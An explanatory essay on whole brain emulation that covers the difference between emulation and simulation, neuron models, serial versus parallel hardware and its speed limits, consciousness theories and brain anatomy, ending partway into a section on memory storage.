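# Whole brain emulation: one fast processor or many processors, and does the machine have to be built like a brain?

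## What the question asks

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the function of a particular brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic plan as scanning the brain's structure in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it ought to act much as the original would. Nobody has yet done this for a mammal. A separate question is what sort of computer could run such a model. A brain consists of billions of slow cells working at once, in areas with different jobs, while a conventional processor core works through one stream of instructions very quickly.

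A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Roughly 69 billion are in the cerebellum, 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than a billion are in the rest of the brain. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to the synapses, the contact points where it acts on other neurons. The number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. For rough calculation we can use 100 trillion, or a little over a thousand per neuron, but this may well be too low, since the best estimate for the neocortex alone is 164 trillion, give or take 17%.

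Neurons fire infrequently. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in patients, often show baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second per neuron, and some cortical neurons reach 10 or 20 during a task. Each spike causes one synaptic event at every synapse it reaches, so at one spike per neuron per second, 100 trillion synapses produce 100 trillion synaptic events a second. Most of the computing goes into these events rather than into the neurons themselves.

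### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A laptop program that plays games written for an old console reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, step by step, but not the voltages in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom apply this idea to brains. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some chosen level of description.

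They also give a stricter version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, from a similar starting state and the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start can grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore only require the copy to stay within the range of behaviour the original could have shown under the same noise.

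Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably generate a plausible but made-up answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or fail to find one.

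The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model has to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synaptic connections, include different cell types, use at least point neurons (explained below) and run at the timescale of spikes. The web edition defines "whole brain" as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, while the full report asks for 90% of the neurons. Every human-scale run so far has been a simulation by either standard, because no synapse-level map of a human brain exists. Such runs can still test hardware, because the machine does much the same work with random wiring as with scanned wiring if the numbers of neurons, synapses and spikes are right. However, real wiring may be easier or harder to divide among processors.

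### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels that could serve as the "chosen level of description", from high-level modules like those in classic AI programs down to quantum interactions inside molecules.

Point neurons are the cheapest serious candidates. A point neuron has no shape, and its state is a few numbers. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, a staple of large simulations, keeps only the membrane voltage u:

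τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Incoming current I, acting through a resistance R, changes the voltage u, which leaks back towards its resting value u_rest over a time of order τ. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for recovery, which lets it produce bursts and other firing patterns that the simpler equation does not. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 describes the ion channels, the pores through which sodium and potassium cross the membrane. It needs four or more variables, though it can still treat the whole cell as a single point.

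Real neurons branch, and the branches do some of the processing. To capture this, modellers divide a neuron into compartments, give each its own voltage and channels, and link neighbouring compartments so that a change in one affects the next. Some of these models have thousands of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five are often enough to represent how the cell body and its input branches interact.

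The finest practical level of simulation is molecular dynamics, which follows individual atoms. Runs typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of simulated time, or a few microseconds on very fast machines, but an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to run a brain this way, but they see a use for it in supplying numbers for coarser models.

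Which level would suffice is unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom's project depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that at some scale the fine detail stops affecting the larger behaviour, just as a computer's logic can be described without its electric currents. A few invited experts, polled informally at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also include ions, metabolites and neurotransmitters. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open. The answer greatly affects the hardware needed, because the operations and bytes required rise steeply with each added layer of detail.

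### Three questions in one

"One fast processor or many, and does the machine have to be built like a brain?" combines at least three questions whose answers can vary independently.

One question is whether to run the emulation serially on one fast processor or in parallel on many. A core executes one or a few streams of instructions, a processor is a chip with one or more cores, and a node is one computer in a cluster. A machine with a single core would have to update all 86 billion neurons one after another before simulated time could advance by one step. A parallel machine divides the neurons among many cores, which update their shares at the same time.

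If there are many processors, they may be identical or specialised, and "specialised" has two senses. A purpose-built chip is hardware designed for neural simulation. SpiNNaker, for example, is a machine made of many small ARM cores, designed around time steps of one millisecond and a simplified number format. An area-dedicated processor can be ordinary hardware, and is specialised only in that it simulates neurons from a single brain area. The simulation method in *OACM* (2026) uses this second kind of specialisation. It splits each area into parts and gives each part an exclusive process, which is a running program with its own memory.

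A machine can have either property without the other. The simulator in *neuroAIx-Framework* runs on purpose-built hardware made from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Its nodes are all alike, and it assigns neurons to them in rotation, regardless of which part of the brain the neurons represent. An ordinary supercomputer can instead reserve a group of standard nodes for each brain area.

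Machines also differ in whether their cores share memory. A core can directly read what another has just written to shared memory, but when memory is distributed, the data has to be sent in a message. Large machines usually combine the two. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each process holds its own subset of the neurons and exchanges messages with the other processes, while several threads within the process use all the cores of a node and its shared memory. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses chips on which every core has its own private memory, so even neighbouring cores on the same chip have to exchange data.

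A designer who chooses many cores must still decide whether the cores should be specialised and how to arrange their memory. A single core leaves neither decision to make, because there is only one memory and no other core to differ from.

The phrase "built like a brain" can also mislead by confusing the structure of the model with the structure of the machine. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's wiring, including its division into areas, but that wiring is data that lists which neurons connect to which, how strongly and with what delay. Lober and colleagues draw a toy network of 18 neurons in three areas, spread over three processes. The conventional scheme assigns neurons to the processes in rotation, which balances the workload but ignores the areas. Their alternative gives each area its own process. The network has the same three areas under both schemes, but under the conventional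 one no part of the machine corresponds to any of them.

So the definition of emulation constrains the software but doesn't directly constrain the layout of the hardware, just as a laptop doesn't have to be built like the console to run the games program. If a brain-like layout turns out to be necessary, the reason will have to be speed, cost or energy.

### How a simulator moves time forward

Most large simulators advance in small time steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds, and repeat a fixed cycle. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the cycle into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver. A network of four neurons is enough to show how these phases work.

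In this example, processor 1 simulates neurons A and B, and processor 2 simulates neurons C and D. A spike from A takes 1.0 ms to reach B and 1.2 ms to reach C, and no connection in the network takes less than 1.0 ms. Both processors start at time zero.

In the update phase, each processor advances its own two neurons through ten steps of 0.1 ms. Neuron A crosses its threshold at 0.3 ms, and processor 1 records the spike. Nothing fires on processor 2. In the collocate phase, processor 1 packs its one spike into a buffer. The processors then communicate by swapping buffers, and processor 2's is empty. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up which of its own neurons A connects to. Processor 2 finds C, calculates that the spike is due at 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 ms, and adds the strength of the synapse to C's input for that time. Processor 1 does the same for B at 1.3 ms. The next cycle runs from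 1.0 to 2.0 ms, so the input from A is already in place when B and C reach those times.

The processors did not communicate during the first millisecond, but they made no error because a spike needs time to travel between two neurons. The shortest such time is the minimum delay, d. A spike fired at any time t after the start of an interval of length d arrives no earlier than t + d, which is after the interval has ended. Activity on processor 1 therefore cannot affect processor 2 until the next interval, so the processors can safely wait until the end of each interval to exchange spikes. If they had waited 2 ms instead, C would already have been simulated past 1.5 ms when it received A's spike, and it might not have fired when it should have.

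The minimum delay is a property of the network model, so the same machine can run longer between data exchanges with some models than with others. Two of the three models in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* have a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, so their processes must exchange data after every step. The third has a minimum delay of 1.5 ms, so its processes can run for fifteen steps between exchanges.

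A single connection with a short delay can force all the processors to exchange spikes more often. If the delay from A to C is cut to 0.1 ms, the two processors have to exchange spikes ten times as often. With that delay on the connection from A to B instead, they can still exchange spikes every 1.0 ms, because A and B are on the same processor, which can handle their traffic internally. Lober and colleagues point out that the interval depends on the shortest delay between neurons on different processes, so brain anatomy could make a difference to the machine. In their toy network, the minimum delay is 0.1 ms within an area and 1.0 ms between areas, so keeping each area together makes the interval between global exchanges ten times as long.

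The simulator in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* varies the cycle by exchanging spikes at intervals of half the minimum delay. This lets it calculate and communicate simultaneously, because spikes from one half-interval travel while the processors compute the next and arrive in time for the one after that. Event-driven simulators calculate only when spikes and synaptic events occur, instead of updating constantly. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could save a great deal of computation, though less in dense networks with high firing rates, and neurons of the Hodgkin–Huxley type are hard to adapt to it. Processors can work independently between exchanges only when the neurons on them interact through delayed spikes. Some neurons also have gap junctions, direct electrical contacts through which current flows continuously, and an emulation that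 had to include many of these across processors would lose at least part of that independence.

The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive community race*, define as

real-time factor = computing time / brain time simulated

A machine that needs 20 seconds to compute 10 seconds of brain activity has a real-time factor of 2. If the factor is below 1, the simulation runs faster than a living brain. Senk and colleagues warn against confusing the real-time factor with speedup, which compares a parallel run with a serial run of the same problem. Suppose one core needs 4,000 seconds to compute a second of brain activity and a hundred cores need 50. The speedup is 80, which is good for a hundred cores, but the real-time factor is 50, so the simulated brain runs at a fiftieth of natural speed.

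Researchers who study learning want real-time factors well below 1, because learning unfolds over hours or days of brain time. But the definition of emulation doesn't include speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly allow the copy to run at a different speed from the original. A program with a factor of a million, which would take more than eleven days to simulate one second of brain time, could still qualify. It would be too slow to hold a conversation or control a robot in the physical world, though a simulated body and surroundings could run at the same slow speed.

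## Theory: what one processor could do, and how fast

A single processor can compute anything that a group of processors can, if it has enough memory and time. So the choice between one and many is a choice about speed, provided a computer can reproduce brain activity at all.

### Why one processor is enough in principle

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that works through one instruction at a time and never runs out of memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any procedure that consists of definite steps. Sandberg and Bostrom base the case for brain emulation on a physical version of the thesis, which claims that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can. If that claim is true and a brain's activity is such a function, a Turing machine can compute it. A Turing machine is serial,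 so the argument applies to a single processor.

One core can do the job of several by performing their updates one after another. In the earlier example of four neurons on two processors, a single core could update A, B, C and D in turn, writing each new value to spare memory so that no neuron receives another's new value too early. After the fourth update, it switches to the new values and moves simulated time forward by one step. It needs as much memory as the two processors had between them and takes about twice as long. If it adds up each neuron's inputs in the same order as they did, it gets the same result down to the last bit.

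The same procedure lets one processor imitate p processors, in any arrangement, in about p times the running time. A single core can imitate a machine with one processor for each brain area, one whose cores share memory, or one whose cores can only send messages. The computation itself therefore doesn't require any particular layout. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that this argument doesn't show that the computation is feasible. A serial emulation could take longer than anyone could wait.

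### The premise that critics deny

The argument assumes that brain activity is computable. Sandberg and Bostrom need only a weak version of this assumption, that any uncomputable part of brain activity makes no functionally relevant difference to behaviour. Critics think it might make a difference, and usually point to quantum physics or to continuous quantities in the brain.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human understanding relies on physics that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for it in quantum effects. Others have proposed that these effects occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry. They cite estimates that the relevant quantum states would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude shorter than the timescale of neural activity.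 Supporters reply that some mechanism may preserve these states for longer.

Quantum effects alone wouldn't refute the universality argument, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough memory. But the brain might require far too much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and they all worked together, an ordinary computer would need 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brain activity would still be computable in that case, but no conventional machine, serial or parallel, could emulate the brain. Penrose makes the stronger claim that brain activity isn't computable at all.

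Another objection is that brains are analog. A voltage can vary continuously, while a computer stores it to a limited number of digits, and a machine with infinitely precise quantities could in theory compute things that no Turing machine can. Noise makes it unlikely that brains do this. A value stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

20 log₁₀(2^M) ≈ 6M decibels

Sandberg and Bostrom note that firing neurons commonly produce field potentials on the order of millivolts, over background noise of tens of microvolts. Seven bits are enough to represent that ratio of roughly 100, or 40 decibels, and simulators usually have far more available. If the brain depends on randomness, a program can generate numbers that look random or read random ones from a physical device.

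Sandberg and Bostrom informally rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computing, analog hardware or true randomness. They say that a clear example of a mental ability that no Turing machine could have would count against their view, as would a long run of failed emulations with no other explanation. But even if they are wrong, that is no reason to prefer many conventional processors to one, because ten million ordinary cores can compute the same functions as one core. If brain activity is uncomputable, neither machine can emulate it.

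### Work, span and parallel speed

Computer scientists compare serial and parallel running times using two quantities. The work, W, is the total number of operations in a computation. The span, S, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so the work is 7. But a parallel machine can add four pairs at once, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two, so the span is 3.

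A machine with p processors needs at least W/p steps, because it can't do more than p operations at a time. It also needs at least S steps, because extra processors can't shorten a chain. Richard Brent proved in 1974 that the running time T needn't be much longer than this:

T ≤ W/p + S

Brent's bound follows from sorting the operations into S layers, so that each operation depends only on earlier layers. With p processors, a layer of w operations takes w/p steps, rounded up, which adds less than one step per layer. All W operations therefore take at most W/p + S steps. Two processors can add the eight numbers in four steps, below the bound of six and a half.

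Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes what happens when part of a program stays serial. If a fraction s of the serial running time can't be divided among processors, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

If s is 1%, a hundred processors give a speedup of about 50, and no number of processors can give more than 100. The law applies to problems of fixed size, such as emulating a particular brain.

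These formulas assume that every operation takes the same time and that exchanging data takes none. Real machines can be faster or slower than the formulas predict. Sandberg and Bostrom report that some neural simulations speed up more than in proportion to the number of processors, because each processor's smaller share of the data fits better into its cache, the small, fast memory beside the core. One simulator in their survey did this with up to 80 processes on a network of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Communication between processors slows the machine down, and for an emulation it sets the final limit on speed.

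### One core at full speed

At 100 trillion synapses and one spike per neuron per second, a human brain produces 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. Suppose that a core running at 5 gigahertz, near the top speed of ordinary processors, handles one event in every clock cycle. It then needs

10¹⁴ / (5 × 10⁹) = 20,000 seconds

or about 5.6 hours for one second of brain time, which is a real-time factor of 20,000.

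One event per cycle is generous, because the core has to find the synapse, read its strength and add that to the receiving neuron's input. No cache can hold 100 trillion synapses, so the data is usually in main memory, and a core waits about 100 nanoseconds for an item from there. If every event involves one such wait, a second of brain time takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 10¹⁵ synapses and four spikes a second, both within current estimates, the same second would take nearly 13 years.

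The core also has to update the neurons themselves. For a simulator that moves forward in fixed time steps, Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of one second of brain time as

cost = c_U · N/Δt + c_P · F · N · k

N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the firing rate and k the number of synapses per neuron, while c_U and c_P are the times needed for one neuron update and one synaptic event. With 86 billion neurons and steps of 0.1 ms, the first term contains 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates, more than eight for every synaptic event. At one update per cycle, they would add two days to the 5.6 hours. But the core can read the neurons quickly in the order they are stored, while the targets of a spike are scattered across memory. Once we include the time spent waiting for memory, the synaptic events again take longer than the updates, at 116 days compared with two.

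An event-driven simulator avoids most of these updates but has to keep a queue of future events in order. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that it is about equally fast for densely connected networks.

To keep up with a living brain, the core would have to finish an event every 10 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁴ seconds). Light travels 3 micrometres in that time. If the core had to receive the data for one event before requesting the data for the next, its memory could be no more than 1.5 micrometres away, because the request and the data must each travel that distance. A ball of solid silicon with that radius contains about 700 billion atoms, so each atom would have to store the data for more than a hundred synapses.

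A faster clock would not be enough either. A core that handles one event per cycle would need to run at 100 terahertz to keep up with real time, which is 20,000 times the speed of the 5-gigahertz core. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss several possible successors to today's chips, including superconducting circuits, which switch at hundreds of gigahertz and need very low temperatures. Even a superconducting core running at 500 gigahertz would be 200 times too slow.

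### Pipelining and streaming

A real core can start one event before the previous one finishes. A simulator can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side. When the neuron fires, the core waits for the first synapse, and the others then arrive in a continuous stream.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. While a core is processing one synapse, it requests the next, and it requests the first synapse of the next spike before finishing the current one. The team found that requesting one synapse ahead worked best. Looking further ahead fetched too much data that the core didn't need, because only a few of the stored synapses are active at any moment.

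Pipelining applies the same idea inside the core. An event goes through several stages, such as reading the synapse, adding its strength and writing the result, and each stage has its own circuits. The core can therefore start a new event before earlier ones finish. If it can keep ten memory requests going at once, the 116 days shrink to about 12.

These techniques are forms of parallelism, because they save time by having several parts of the machine work simultaneously. Even the estimate of 5.6 hours relied on them, since no event can go through all its stages in a single cycle of 0.2 nanoseconds. Like a multiprocessor, they require most events within a time step to be independent of one another. If each event depended on the result of the previous one, neither a pipeline nor extra processors would help.

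A pipelined processor at 5 gigahertz would have to complete 20,000 events per cycle to run a human brain in real time. It could sit on one chip and count as one processor, but it would be highly parallel inside.

### Izhikevich's run of 2005

We can compare the serial estimate with a real run. In October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the Izhikevich neuron model, simulated one second of activity in a network the size of a human brain. The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes the announcement from his website. The network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, and simulating the one second took 50 days on a cluster of 27 3-gigahertz processors.

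The often-repeated figure of 50 days comes from a web announcement and a conference abstract, which are weaker sources than a full paper with methods and timings. *Large brain simulations* (Gruber, 2013) reproduces the announcement from the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, where Izhikevich worked. The announcement cites a 2005 Society for Neuroscience abstract by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman.

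The model represented a 300 by 300 millimetre sheet of cortex and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in living brains. According to the institute, it had the same anatomy as a smaller, more detailed model, but its synapses didn't change with experience.

Sandberg and Bostrom list the connections as random and "generated on the fly". The program recalculated a neuron's connections whenever it needed them instead of storing 10¹⁵ synapses. TCU 360's *researcher imitates real brain activity*, a student newspaper's report on a lecture by Izhikevich, says the run processed more than 10,000 terabytes, or about ten bytes per synapse. An emulation would have to store the wiring found in the scan, because no simple formula will regenerate the wiring of a particular person's brain.

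The run used 27 × 50 = 1,350 processor-days, so a single processor would have needed about 3.7 years. With a tenth as many synapses, it would have needed 135 days, close to the estimate of 116. If the neurons fired once a second on average, each synaptic event took about 117 nanoseconds, compared with 100 in the estimate.

The match is partly luck, because the average firing rate could have been quite different, the total includes the neuron updates, and the program spent time regenerating synapses instead of reading them from memory. But it still suggests that a serial emulation on ordinary hardware would need months for each second of brain time, even with very simple neurons.

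At the same efficiency, running the simulation in real time would have taken about 117 million of the 2005 processors. TCU 360 reports that Izhikevich thought just under a million might be enough by 2016, so he must have expected each processor to become more than a hundred times as fast.

### How fast many processors could go

If one core needs 10⁷ seconds to simulate a second of brain time, a parallel machine needs a speedup of ten million to run in real time. By Amdahl's law, the serial part of the program must take less than a ten-millionth of the single-core running time, or one second out of 116 days. A routine that takes negligible time on one core, such as copying all the spikes into a single list, could therefore keep the whole machine from reaching real time.

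Simulating brain activity requires very little serial work. With steps of 0.1 ms, a second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. Each depends on the one before, because a neuron's voltage now helps determine its voltage a moment later. If we count each step as one operation, the span is 10,000. The work is about 10¹⁵ operations, including neuron updates and synaptic events, so around 10¹¹ operations in each step could run simultaneously. By Brent's bound, extra processors keep speeding up the simulation until there are about 100 billion of them, or roughly one for each neuron.

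An event-driven simulator still has to run a chain of dependent steps. A neuron with a little over a thousand synapses, each delivering one spike a second, receives an input about once every millisecond, so it must process about a thousand inputs one after another for each second of brain time. With 10,000 synapses, the inputs arrive every 0.1 ms on average, and the chain is as long as it would be with fixed 0.1 ms time steps.

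In practice, the gains stop much earlier because processors take time to exchange spikes. Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a message that makes a single hop through LineShine's network. Suppose every step of 0.1 ms requires one exchange, and each exchange takes 1 microsecond. One second of brain activity then requires 10,000 exchanges, which take 0.01 seconds, so the emulation can run at most 100 times as fast as a living brain. Extra processors can't raise this limit because they don't make the messages arrive sooner.

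If the minimum delay is 1 ms, the processors only need to exchange spikes 1,000 times per second of brain time. The exchanges now take 1 ms altogether, and the limit rises to 1,000 times real time. In general,

maximum speed relative to a living brain = minimum delay / time for one exchange

These limits leave out the time spent on calculations between exchanges. If the calculations in each 0.1 ms step took 50 nanoseconds, they would add half a millisecond per second of brain time. That would hardly affect the limit of 100, but it would lower the limit of 1,000 to about 670.

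An exchange on a large machine also takes more than one hop. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, a process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The program groups these messages and passes them through relays. In the arrangement that generally worked best, a message may need three hops, which take at least 3.2 microseconds and lower the limit of 100 to about 31.

The program recovers some of this time because spikes have different delays. Spikes in the model took 76 time steps on average to reach their targets, and a few took more than 350. The program first sends the spikes that must leave immediately, then uses spare network capacity to send others early while the processors calculate. Most of the communication then overlaps with calculation and adds no time, provided there is enough calculation. There wasn't enough when the team spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes.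 Some spikes also have a delay of only one step, and the machine can't start the next step at their destination until they arrive.

### An emulation in two places

The same limit applies to an emulation that runs in more than one building. Sandberg and Bostrom take 1 ms as the shortest delay across a whole brain, based on fibres that carry signals at 100 metres a second. If the emulation runs in real time and messages travel at the speed of light, the computers can be up to 300 kilometres apart without adding to that delay. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the distance to 200 kilometres. A faster emulation has to be more compact, with a limit of 2 kilometres of fibre at 100 times real time and 200 metres at 1,000 times.

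London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a message between them takes at least 28 ms through fibre. If an emulation had half its neurons in each city and a minimum delay of 1 ms between the halves, it would run at least 28 times slower than a living brain, regardless of how many processors each site had. If the designers could divide the brain so that only connections with delays of 10 ms or more crossed the Atlantic, the minimum slowdown would fall to a factor of 2.8. Connections with a delay of 0.1 ms could span no more than 20 kilometres if the emulation were to run in real time.

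### Whether experience depends on the hardware

According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour perfectly and still lack the person's experience. The theory's central quantity is Φ (phi), which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes as a measure of how far the whole of a system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. A system that can't be reduced to separate parts in this sense is a "complex", and its Φ measures how conscious it is. In this theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects in the machine, not on the program it runs.

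In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this to a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer is a physical object and has some Φ. But each component in a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes with very low Φ, each existing on the timescale of the computer's clock.

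In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues compared a system of a few simple logical units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it exactly. The two are functionally equivalent, but when the team applied the theory to both, the computer lacked the integrated structure of the system it simulated.

If the theory is right, adding conventional processors won't help, and neither will giving each brain area its own, because they all contain the same kind of digital circuit. Purpose-built chips might not help either, since some, such as SpiNNaker's, still run neurons as software. But the theory doesn't require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Such a machine would presumably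 need physical parts that affect one another much as neurons do, which would make it like a brain in a far more literal sense than assigning processors to areas would.

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does and how its internal states affect one another, not on its material. A detailed emulation reproduces all the relevant interactions between neurons as well as the outward behaviour, so they see no reason to deny it the consciousness we grant to other people. They can reply to the comparison with a star that some simulations do what the original does. For example, a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

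Functionalists can also appeal to gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with artificial parts that interact with the rest of the brain in the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say they feel. If the finished artificial brain has no experience, the person's experience must have faded or stopped without their ever reporting it. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that the philosopher John Searle accepts such a loss, but functionalists find it hard to believe.

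The unfolding argument is another criticism of integrated information theory. A network with feedback loops can have a counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but in which signals only travel forward. The theory assigns the counterpart a Φ of zero, however high the Φ of the original. The critics conclude that no behavioural experiment could confirm this difference, so the theory is either false or untestable. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that systems with the same behaviour can differ in consciousness. It treats consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so tests of function could never settle whether a system is conscious. The dispute remains open, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) cites both the unfolding argument and the paper by Findlay and colleagues.

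But the dispute is about experience, not performance. Tononi and Koch's argument gives no reason to expect the simulated brain to behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria also separate the two questions. They suggest that no strong metaphysical assumption is needed for an emulation to do a human job. Only a "mind emulation", which has subjective experiences of its own, requires that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. They leave that criterion aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude consciousness from their assessment. A laboratory studying epilepsy in an emulated brain could also set consciousness aside, but someone who hopes to live on as an emulation could not.

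## Anatomy: specialised areas, stored memory and signal delays

The brain only partly resembles a network of specialised processors, though people who expect an emulation to need such processors often point to it. The cortex has about a hundred areas, which all work at once while exchanging signals. Many are linked to particular jobs such as vision or speech, but the areas do different jobs mostly because they have different connections. They also have no equivalent of the shared memory that processors in a computer can use.

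### Evidence for specialised areas

The oldest evidence comes from injuries. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient with damage in the left frontal lobe who understood speech but could say little more than the syllable "tan". In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. Neuropsychologists call such a contrast a double dissociation. Because the problems were opposite, speaking and understanding must depend at least partly on different tissue. Broca's patient alone would not show this, because speaking might just be harder than understanding and so fail first after any injury.

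Vision can also break down selectively. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to a light there. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* groups them with amnesic and split-brain patients, who could also respond to things they did not consciously perceive or remember.

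An injury can show that the damaged tissue is necessary for a task, but not that it does the task alone. The injury may also cut fibres that connect other areas. When researchers scanned the preserved brain of Broca's patient in 2007, they found that the damage went deep into the white matter, which contains long-range fibres.

The clearest difference in circuitry is between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are granule cells, tiny neurons with only about four inputs each. Their fibres run in parallel past the much larger Purkinje cells, each of which collects signals from 100,000 or more fibres. Granule cells don't excite one another, so signals mostly flow in one direction. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs, many from nearby neurons that it can influence in return, so activity circulates.

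With four inputs each, the granule cells receive about 280 billion synapses in total, less than 0.2% of the estimated 164 trillion in the neocortex. A processor simulating granule cells would spend most of its time updating neurons, while one simulating cortex would have to handle about 10,000 synapses per neuron. Giving every processor the same number of neurons would therefore divide the work very unevenly, unless each received a similar mixture of the two kinds of neuron.

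### Similar circuits with different connections

Within the cortex, there is less reason to think of the areas as different kinds of processor. Lober and colleagues note that the local circuit looks very similar whether it handles sight, sound or movement planning. It also differs little between mice and humans, although the human brain is about a thousand times larger by volume. They attribute the areas' different functions to the long-range connections between them.

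Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this idea by rewiring the brains of newborn ferrets. The researchers removed the normal input to the hearing part of the thalamus on one side of the brain, along with some of the usual targets of the optic nerve. Fibres from the eye then grew into the hearing pathway, which carried visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that many neurons there had become selective for the orientation of lines, as neurons in the visual cortex are. The neurons also formed an orientation map similar to the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly.

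Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether the rewired ferrets experienced light as light or as sound. They trained the animals to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light, showing the light only to the normal half of the brain. When they later showed it to the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The rewired auditory cortex could support vision, although the animals saw less sharply with it.

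Cortex can take on a new function in people too. In 1997, Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age while they read Braille. The pulses made them misread the letters, but didn't impair touch in the same way in sighted people. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She had not walked until she was seven, and her speech was slurred, but her difficulties with movement were only mild to moderate. These cases all involve changes early in life, and adults often recover much less after a large stroke. An emulation of an ordinary person also couldn't leave out the cerebellum, because the rest of that person's brain developed with one.

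A healthy area also takes part in many tasks. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical cortical region was active in nine of the eleven. The regions were large, so different neurons within one may have served different tasks, but it is still wrong to think of a region as a processor with a single program.

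Cortical areas are therefore more like identical processors with different data and connections. A designer could assign each area to a group of ordinary nodes, but the anatomy gives little reason to build a different chip for each.

### Where memories are stored

A conventional computer keeps its data in memory and fetches it when the processor needs it. In the brain, synapses both store information and help compute with it. A synapse's strength records what the brain has learned and also determines how strongly the next spike affects the receiving neuron.

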